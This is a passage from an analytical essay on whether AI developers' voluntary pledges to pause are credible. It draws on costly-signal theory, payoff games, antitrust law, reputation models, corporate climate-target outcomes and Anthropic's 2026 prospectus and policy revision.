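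Rivals matter more to companies than to states, and having many close rivals makes a company's commitments less credible on balance. No other country could have defended West Berlin if the United States had abandoned it, but if one AI developer pauses, another may build much the same model. The pause can then hurt the developer more and protect people less. Competition does help in one respect, because customers angry about a broken promise can switch developers more easily than citizens can switch governments. But customers who wanted the new model may not be angry enough to leave.

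A company also has little ability to check what its rivals are doing. During the Cold War, governments used satellites to count each other's missiles and later let in inspectors under arms control treaties. A developer has no right to inspect a competitor's data centres. This matters little for a promise that applies whatever others do, but it makes a commitment that depends on competitors' behaviour less credible, because the company may wrongly believe that a rival has stopped exercising restraint, or may find it convenient to believe so.

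### Four kinds of costly signal

A company could try to make up for these weaknesses by sending costly signals. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory of such signals to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it while Toner was on OpenAI's board. Of the four kinds of cost they used, tied hands and sunk costs come from Fearon, and Quek developed the theory of the other two.

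Quek classifies signals by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on its later behaviour. Instalment costs, such as the expense of running a foreign military base, fall due in the future whatever the sender does. The sender pays reducible costs at once but can recover or offset them by keeping its word. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but reduces the harm it would suffer in a future war, which makes its threat to fight more believable.

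The table gives a private-company example of each kind of signal, taken from CSET's list of costly AI signals, and shows how believable people found each kind in Quek's experiments.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example for an AI company | Quek's credibility scores at no, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Publish information about a model's dangerous abilities | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
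| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Invest in facilities for testing models | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Commit to monitoring incidents in real time | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, with some or all of it recoverable by keeping its word | Publish impact assessments and internal audit results | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that X's signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each person saw one kind of cost at one level, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. At the low level, only reducible costs made the threat significantly more believable. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs also helped. High instalment costs did not make the threat significantly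 more believable than no cost did, perhaps because people discount future costs.

The scores can't safely be compared between rows because the wording of the signals clearly affected them. Costless signals should be equally believable whatever their label, but their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap larger than the whole effect of tying hands in the experiment. Quek also measured what people believe about an imaginary country, not whether a real company will keep a promise.

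Reducible costs may also suit AI companies for a separate reason. Sunk costs work as signals between states because a government that cares more about an ally also gains more from deterring an attack on it. But a developer that cares little about safety can gain just as much goodwill from looking careful as one that cares a great deal. If goodwill is worth $1 billion to each, both will spend $500 million on a testing facility, and outsiders won't learn which one is serious.

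Now suppose a safety investment costs $2 billion but would save a company $1.5 billion when it later carries out its promised response. A company that expects to reach the trigger and keep its promise faces a net cost of $500 million, while one that expects to break its promise faces the full $2 billion. With $1 billion of goodwill at stake, only the first company has a reason to invest. The investment also lowers C, the cost of the response, which makes follow-through more likely even if the leadership later changes. CSET suggests investing in AI models whose workings people can interpret, which could have this effect if it makes safeguards cheaper to design and check. CSET also suggests publishing audit results, but this fits the category less well because it is unclear how keeping a promise would pay back the cost of publishing them.

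Quek acknowledges that the sender may stop bearing instalment costs. A company could break a promise to monitor incidents for ten years, so the promise may need a contract or some other penalty behind it.

CSET also warned that a company's signals can undercut each other. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks in 2023, but CSET judged that the rush of activity after ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed this sign of the company's commitment to safety.

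Anthropic delayed releasing its Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable one. CSET counted this as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up business it could not later win back. The delay was good evidence that the company would give up being first to market, but much weaker evidence that it would hold a model back while rivals were selling a similar one.

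## What does keeping the promise cost when rivals carry on?

A developer that pauses alone loses sales and falls behind in research while still paying for its computers. These losses largely determine C, the cost of the response in the inequality C ≤ d(R + L + B) + V. Outsiders had little evidence of how large they were until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market flotation.

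### What a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts sales at $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and they rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the third. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, considers that a poor quarter. He blames some unpopular Claude models and competition from OpenAI's Astra, and expects Claude Opus 5.5 to win customers back. A developer's position can evidently change within months even when nobody pauses. Many customers can also switch easily. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which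 develop rival models.

Anthropic must also pay for computing capacity it may never use. Its contract with Amazon sets a minimum of $110 billion through April 2036, and Anthropic must pay any shortfall. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, gives minimums of $111.1 billion for Google through July 2033 and $31.4 billion for Microsoft through May 2033. The October draft has much the same figures. Spread evenly, the three minimums come to about $2.6 billion a month.

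Other contracts are more flexible. Anthropic can cancel most of a deal with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, on 90 days' notice. Published totals for all the contracts range from $518 billion in Reuters to $900.9 billion in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, partly because they count different things. Anthropic redacted its own total in the public filing, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes.

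The table estimates how the costs grow with the length of a delay. It assumes that without a delay, monthly sales would have kept growing by 45% a quarter from their third-quarter average of $5.6 billion, and that a delay stops all growth. The second assumption is too pessimistic for a short delay, since existing models would still attract customers. The last row is based on Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete doubles about every four months.

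| | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost if growth stops | $0.7 billion | $4.8 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft | $2.6 billion | $7.7 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Length of task rivals' models can do, compared with the start | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

The minimum payments grow in proportion to the delay, while lost sales and the gap with rivals grow faster. A six-month delay loses four times as many sales as a three-month one. Lost profit would be smaller than lost sales, because about a third of Anthropic's revenue goes to serving customers, partner fees and marketing.

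Adding the minimum payments to the lost sales would overstate C, because Anthropic owes the money whether it pauses or not. But the contracts do limit how long it can pause. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than eight times its minimum payments for six months, so a pause as short as its own six-week training delay would not ruin it. But Tom's Hardware estimates that the five biggest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. A company with such contracts needs its sales to keep growing, and its leaders know this when they decide whether a trigger has occurred.

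The cost also depends on what the company pauses. Holding back a finished model loses sales at once, while pausing the training of a new one frees computing capacity. At least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half went on training, research and internal use. The company told investors that customers wanted more capacity than it had, so it could sell some of the capacity freed by a training pause. The pause might therefore cost little until the next model was late.

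A pause that also stops staff from using a new model slows their research, which delays the next model if the new one would have helped build it. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat smaller, and staff who lost access to the newest model would still have older ones.

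### The argument against pausing alone

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep its own risks acceptable whatever other developers did. In the version in force since July 2026, it separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It blames a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each has reason not to. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It says this has not happened yet.

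The argument is strongest when a careful company has a reckless rival close behind. Suppose the risk of catastrophe depends on which company builds a very powerful system first. In this invented example, the risk is 5% if the careful company hurries, 2% if it pauses and still finishes first, and 15% if its rival finishes first. Pausing then reduces the overall risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below about 23%. A pause of a few weeks might meet that condition, but a year's pause probably would not.

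It is also doubtful that rivals will advance just as fast without the leader, as the argument assumes. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and Mint's account of the prospectus suggests that these include other developers training their models on Claude's answers. A leader that withholds a model denies those developers this training data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

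A company that briefly paused work on its next model could continue its safety research on current models, which customers would still pay to use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well.

Rivals might even copy a pause. Amodei's November essay describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt responsible practices after losing recruits to Anthropic because of them. But most such practices demand much less of a company than holding back a product. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

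Anthropic's argument is therefore weak against a short pause by a clear leader and fairly strong against a long pause by a company with close rivals. In its policy, a company could promise the short pause unconditionally and make only the long one depend on what others do.

Anthropic can also partly justify going ahead by citing marginal risk, the risk its models add to what others already create. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors. The company must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to raise public awareness of the danger. These checks are useful, but every developer could pass them and still continue development.

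For example, two companies might both sell models that could help someone make a biological weapon. If either company withdrew its model, that person would use the other one. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the two models together create all of it.

The same thing can happen when the risks are separate. If five developers each run an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 41%. If one stops, it falls to 34%, so each developer adds less than 7 percentage points. If each thinks its profits justify adding up to 8 points of risk, all five carry on. But if the other four had stopped, the fifth would add the full 10 points and would stop too. Judging by marginal risk therefore makes carrying on easiest to justify when most developers are already taking the risk.

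### A game for two companies

A simple game shows how much a company's choice can depend on what it expects its rival to do. The table gives the company's payoffs, and the rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | −2 |
| Company continues | 2 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 on average, and continuing is worth 2p. Pausing is at least as good as continuing only if 5p − 2 ≥ 2p, or p ≥ 2/3. Two companies that both prefer a joint pause can therefore fail to get one if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to pause.

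If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 2 to 4, a company that is certain its rival will pause gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. Continuing is still better if the rival continues too, so trusting the rival to pause no longer gives the company a reason to pause.

Anthropic's statements suggest that continuing alone is very attractive. In its June essay, Anthropic calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on could inherit the lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to build better AI. Executives who seriously fear a catastrophe would value the lead less, but outsiders can't easily tell how much less.

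A penalty can make a joint pause possible again. If a company that continues alone always loses 2, its payoff falls from 4 to 2, and each company again needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will pause. If the chance of detection is only 60%, the expected payoff from continuing alone is 2.8, and each needs to be about 91% sure. At 40% detection, that payoff is 3.2, and continuing is better whatever the other company does.

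Shorter pauses also help, by reducing what a company loses if it pauses alone. If that loss falls from 2 to 0.5 and the table's other payoffs stay the same, the confidence the company needs that its rivals will pause too falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Companies could agree to pause for a few weeks at a time and check on each other before each renewal. The prospectus figures support this, since the losses from a delay start small and then grow quickly.

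*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models larger races, in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first. Extra teams and greater hostility between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Publishing a model's test scores could therefore encourage a rival that finds itself just behind to take more risks. The finding doesn't count against checking whether a rival has paused, because that check concerns the rival's conduct, not its capabilities.

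Han and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled companies that could either make a binding agreement to act safely or decide independently how to act. Peers or an institution sanctioned companies that broke an agreement. This arrangement led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race the study considered, whereas punishing all risky behaviour sometimes did harm. The result supports voluntary pledges only where somebody can detect and punish a breach.

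### Pledges to slow down together

Several AI companies spoke publicly in 2026 about slowing down together. In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This was a forecast rather than a commitment, and it depended on verification systems that did not exist. Anthropic promised to research such systems, help build them and organise discussions. It sensibly observed that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but it did not set these terms.

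A month later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped it would establish common knowledge of the possible need to coordinate. In the two-company game, such knowledge could raise each side's estimate of p, although most signatories do not decide what their companies do.

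In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies slow the rate at which their models improve, without halting training. He committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer, access similar to an employee's. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would coordinate to limit the pace of progress, and governments would later do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed in reply that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to admit evaluators too. Neither company promised to slow down by any particular amount.

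Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call. He added that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies that only withheld their models would still be racing, and their staff might be using systems that outsiders had never examined.

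In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This should lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would join a complete pause, though it does not strictly contradict the June forecast, which depended on other countries' developers stopping too. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so stopping would depend on the company's own opinion. He described its latest voluntary measures as first steps that it hoped to formalise over time.

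If companies agreed to slow down, outsiders would struggle to detect a breach. Anthropic's June essay notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Watching a data centre would not be conclusive either, because Anthropic uses its computers as a single pool for training, research and customers, and does not disclose how it divides them. Evaluators inside the company could see more, but Mowshowitz says in a thezvi review of the November essay that developers have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

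A joint standards body might eventually supply common rules and checks. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned their own authority, modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information).

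The plan does not yet oblige any company to slow down. The comparison with FINRA also leaves out that FINRA's power comes from the law. Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public are legally required to join, and FINRA answers to a federal regulator, so expulsion can close a firm. An AI developer could leave a purely voluntary body and keep selling its models. Membership would bind companies more tightly if they put money at stake or if large customers refused to buy from non-members.

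### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law may forbid the most credible kind of mutual pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. A promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

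The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most risk. An arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

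A shared trigger, regular checks and a penalty for defecting would make a joint pause between companies more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Companies that agreed to pause together could not rely on safety as a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks courts might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause, because most of the people at risk are not parties to any sale. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages. Felstead argues that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter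 even cooperation that is clearly beneficial.

The companies disagree about how serious the problem is. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver for safety coordination, but that the three companies could work together without one. Lehane may be right about shared testing standards, but an agreement on when to hold back products is much riskier. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

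The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help by issuing guidance. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested that they promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors. But guidance would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. A statute that required developers to stop at set capability thresholds would remove most of the antitrust risk, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

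## How strongly does reputation hold a company to its word?

When no contract or statute backs a pledge to pause, the main outside penalty for breaking it is damage to the company's reputation, the term R in the inequality C ≤ d(R + L + B) + V. Economists give two reasons why that damage might be enough to make a company keep its pledge. The company may lose profitable business for years if it breaks its word, and it may persuade others that it will always keep its word by doing so now.

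### The business a company would lose

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would deliver the quality it had promised if no court could enforce the promise. The firms in their model care only about money. Customers can't judge a product's quality before buying it, but if a firm cheats one of them, all of them find out and stop buying from it.

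Even these customers can't keep a firm honest in a perfectly competitive market. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so the firm has no future profit to lose and gains by cheating once. It keeps its word only if the price is far enough above its recoverable costs that the future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating. By this reasoning, a price war between AI developers would make their promises less reliable, because each would have less future profit to lose.

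A simple version shows how large the future losses have to be. Suppose that breaking a promise gains a company g once and loses it π in every later quarter. The company values next quarter's profit at δ times this quarter's, where δ is its patience multiplied by the chance that its relationship with customers continues. The lost profits are then worth:

δπ + δ²π + δ³π + … = δπ/(1 − δ)

The company keeps its promise if this is at least as much as g, which means that:

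δ ≥ g/(g + π)

If g is 6 and π is 1 (both invented), δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.857, for the company to keep its promise. A company with a patience factor of 0.97 and a 90% chance each quarter that the relationship continues has a δ of 0.873. The profits it would lose by breaking its promise are worth 6.9, which is more than g, so it keeps the promise. If the chance of continuing falls to 85%, δ is 0.825 and the lost profits are worth 4.7, so it breaks the promise. The relationship lasts two and a half years on average in the first case and about 20 months in the second, so a modest change in its expected length can reverse the company's decision.

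Klein and Leffler's assumptions also make honesty easier than it usually is. The company with a δ of 0.873 would break its promise too if customers had less than an 87% chance of finding out, or if it expected them to forgive it in less than four years.

Anthropic's sales figures give a rough idea of how much an AI developer could lose by breaking a pledge. Suppose it permanently lost 5% of its sales, or $0.84 billion a quarter at the level of the third quarter of 2026. With δ at 0.873, the total loss would be worth $5.8 billion. That is more than the $4.8 billion in sales that the previous section estimates a three-month delay might lose, but far less than the $19.4 billion for a six-month delay. If Anthropic expected its sales to grow by 10% a quarter, the same 5% would be worth about $20 billion, which is also more than the estimated loss from a six-month delay. A company that expects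 to last and keep growing therefore has much more to lose by breaking its word, though nobody knows whether customers would cut their spending by 5%, or at all.

### Passing for a committed company

Reputation can also work through doubt about what a company wants. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, started from a puzzle about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the store can respond by starting a price war, which loses money, or by sharing the market. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. The rival in the town before can work this out and enters too. By backward induction, so does every other rival, and the store never fights.

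Kreps and Wilson then added a small chance that the store is fierce, meaning that it enjoys fighting. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight too, because a single retreat would reveal that it is ordinary, and later rivals would all enter. Suppose a rival would gain as much by entering unopposed as it would lose in a price war, and sees a 10% chance that the store is fierce. Rivals then stay out until only three towns remain, whether the store began with ten towns or a hundred. With a 1% chance, they stay out until six remain. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion article, also found that fighting early rivals at a loss can be rational because it deters later ones.

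A developer that cares little about safety could imitate a careful one in the same way, keeping its promises as long as many more occasions lie ahead. Its good conduct would then be very weak evidence that it cares about safety. In the example, both kinds of store would fight in the early towns, so a rival who saw a fight there would still put the chance that the store is fierce at 10%. In the third-last town, an ordinary store fights only a third of the time, so seeing a fight raises the estimate to 25%. Outsiders should likewise learn more from one damaging delay late in a race than from years of easy compliance.

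### When one race seems decisive

A company that believes the race to build very powerful AI will soon produce a permanent leader has less reason to care about its reputation afterwards. If it sees only a 50% chance each quarter that its present relationships will still matter, its δ is 0.485, and the lost profits in the first example are worth 0.9, against a gain of 6 from breaking its word. Winning the race would also raise that gain. If g is 20, δ has to be at least 0.952 for reputation to hold the company to its word. A company with a patience factor of 0.97 reaches that level only if its relationships have a 98% chance of continuing each quarter.

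In the chain-store model, an ordinary store stops pretending to be tough in the last town, because it has no later towns where a reputation would help it. A company in a race it thinks decisive is in the same position. This is a serious problem for pledges to pause. Such pledges matter most at the highest capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's for AI self-improvement, but those thresholds describe the models that a company is most likely to think decisive, so reputation may be weakest there.

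Reputation would probably keep some of its force even in a race that seemed decisive. Executives can't be sure which race is the last, and they may expect courts, voters or their own staff to judge them whoever wins. But a company's belief that the race is decisive weakens its promises even if the belief is wrong, so executives who talk about winning the future once and for all give outsiders reason to trust their pledges less.

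### What happened to companies that missed climate targets

Corporate climate targets offer a large test of whether anybody punishes companies for failing to do what they said they would. They differ from conditional safety commitments in having a deadline instead of a trigger, and a company can miss a target through bad luck. But companies make both kinds of commitment voluntarily, report on their own progress and receive praise years before the result.

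Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets expired in 2020. They used the companies' reports to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
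| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target counted as having disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it without disclosing the result. Some of these companies had set more ambitious goals, but where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome, 63% would have missed the old target. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. Finnair's 2020 financial statements did not mention the target that expired that year, and the airline had by then set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

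Missing a target had no significant effect on a company's share price, its environmental coverage in the media or the number of environmental proposals from its shareholders. Its environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, except that one agency marked down companies that had missed easy targets. Yet announcing the targets had improved both media coverage and ratings. Jiang and colleagues call this a possible "free lunch". They found that neither the pandemic nor overambitious targets explained the lack of punishment.

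Companies that admitted failure ran more risk of media coverage than those that kept quiet. Of 78 companies that missed their targets and published sustainability reports, 26 acknowledged the failure, and all three failures that reached the media were among those 26. Two of them, at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, made headlines. The companies' shares did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected from the day before the article to ten days after, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases can't establish much, since share prices move for many reasons, but they are consistent with the idea that R can be considerable and that companies escape it because d is tiny.

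Jiang and colleagues found that companies setting climate targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which could mean that more of them were making promises they didn't intend to keep. In 2025, 84% of companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms disclosed a climate target, according to a report by Andrew Jones of the Conference Board, a business research group. The report, on which Tonello's *Emission Impossible* (2026) is based, describes many of the targets as at risk.

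People object to inconsistency when someone points it out. In experiments from 2009, the marketing researchers Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed consumers a company's statement of its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. Consumers thought the company more hypocritical if the statement came before the conduct than if it came after. A message that prepared them for criticism of the company softened their reaction. But the experimenters told these consumers about the inconsistency, and the consumers could disapprove without giving up a product they liked.

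People are much more likely to notice an AI developer openly retreating from a pledge than a company missing a climate target, because only a few companies lead AI development and specialist journalists read each new version of their policies. But a developer that quietly decided a test result fell short of the threshold might escape attention as easily as Finnair did.

### Do a state's past actions count?

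Political scientists have argued for decades about whether governments judge each other by their records. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. He argues that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to the circumstances, so they don't expect it to back down again.

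Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, reached a similar conclusion about the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, regardless of whether the two countries had kept earlier commitments. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press also observed that the same leaders who ignore their enemies' records take great care over their own, because they assume their enemies will study them.

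Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, tested whether reputation matters using data on 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001. A country that had yielded without using force the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years, after allowing for how often each got into disputes. They think critics such as Press looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong time, because by the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used an adversary's past to judge how much it cares and don't need to bring it up again. Argentina's foreign minister, for instance, wrongly concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that it would not fight for the Falkland Islands in 1982.

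Some weakness that the data don't capture may lead countries both to yield and to attract challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly dealt with this by comparing each pair of countries with itself over time, and the effect remained. That makes a good case that past behavior has some effect. Press's evidence is still a useful warning, because power and interests mattered more than reputation in many of the statistical comparisons too. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of newer books, describes growing agreement among researchers that reputation matters, but criticizes their concentration on reputations for resolve.

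A reputation for keeping promises is closer to what an AI developer needs. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes research reporting that countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms.

Three of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's more detailed findings also seem relevant to companies:

- Reputation mostly stays within one subject. A country that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge, while yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant. A developer that drops a safety pledge may therefore lose trust in its other safety pledges without customers doubting that its software will work.
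- Onlookers learn less than participants. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the country that had won the concession, yielding raised the chance of a challenge by about 60%, instead of more than doubling it.
- A new leader doesn't get a clean slate. Countries faced about the same extra risk whether or not the leader who had yielded was still in power, so a company's next chief executive may have to live with promises that a predecessor broke.

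### Who can punish an AI developer

A developer has several audiences, and those that can see most are not always those with the most reason to act.

| Audience | What it can see | What it can do | What may hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Internal tests and decisions, if colleagues share them | Object, resign or report a breach | Their jobs and shares gain value if the company goes ahead |
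| Recruits | Published policies and what staff tell them | Work elsewhere | Rivals may promise even less |
| Customers | The product and the news | Switch to a rival | Many want the model that a pause would delay |
| Investors | Accounts and the risks that the company discloses | Withhold money, sell shares or use their votes | They may profit from the breach |
| Regulators and legislators | Public reports and whatever the law lets them demand | Investigate, pass laws or withhold government contracts | They need legal powers and political support |

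Staff are probably the most important audience for a secret breach, since other audiences may depend on them to find out about it. But staff also help create the reputation that a breach would damage. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, is quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Habryka argued that these assurances made it socially acceptable to work there, and that some of the senior employees who gave them had since become very rich. Employees in that position would risk a lot of their own money by exposing a breach.

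Some audiences may also respect a company more if it keeps competing. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses*, that if the company stopped training leading models while others went ahead, it would have no "real credibility to talk about risks at all". Governments seeking technical advice may see it that way, but people who had trusted Anthropic to stop seem less likely to.

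### Reactions to Anthropic's 2026 revision

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Commentators who followed the company closely reacted harshly. Transformer called the principle behind the old policy "dead". Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on and had made it harder for anyone to trust the company in future.

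Forecasters had also lost faith in the old promises. Habryka had set up a prediction market where people could bet on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by 1 April the market probability was about 0%. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of the policy's credibility, but traders may have had doubts well before February, and a low forecast does not itself cost Anthropic money.

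Some critics went further and concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. If many people think this way, Anthropic's rivals bear part of the damage from its decision. Klein and Leffler describe a similar problem in markets where customers can't tell which firm made a product. A firm that cheats in such a market harms the whole industry and bears only part of the loss, so it has less reason to be honest.

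Customers and investors did not visibly penalize Anthropic for the revision. The sales figures in its prospectus imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the revision. Its large cash reserves at the end of June hardly suggest that investors had deserted it. But because sales grew by almost 150% in a quarter, the total could hide a substantial loss of business. If the revision had driven away 5% of customers' spending, for example, Anthropic would have lost about $0.6 billion in second-quarter revenue.

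The effect on hiring and departures is harder to judge. Mowshowitz says people had made major life decisions partly because they believed an earlier assurance that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. This suggests that such statements can influence where people work, but it doesn't show how many turned down a job or resigned over the revision. To estimate that, researchers would need monthly counts of resignations and accepted job offers at Anthropic and its rivals, from before and after February.

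Even those figures would not show what caused a change, because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon the same week. The company refused to let the American military use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a Friday deadline for it to give way, and the government was considering ending all its agreements with the company, according to the Financial Times report that Transformer cites. The dispute could have lost Anthropic government contracts while attracting customers and recruits who admired its stand. Transformer called the stand admirable in the same article that condemned the revision, and Mowshowitz also gave the company credit for it.

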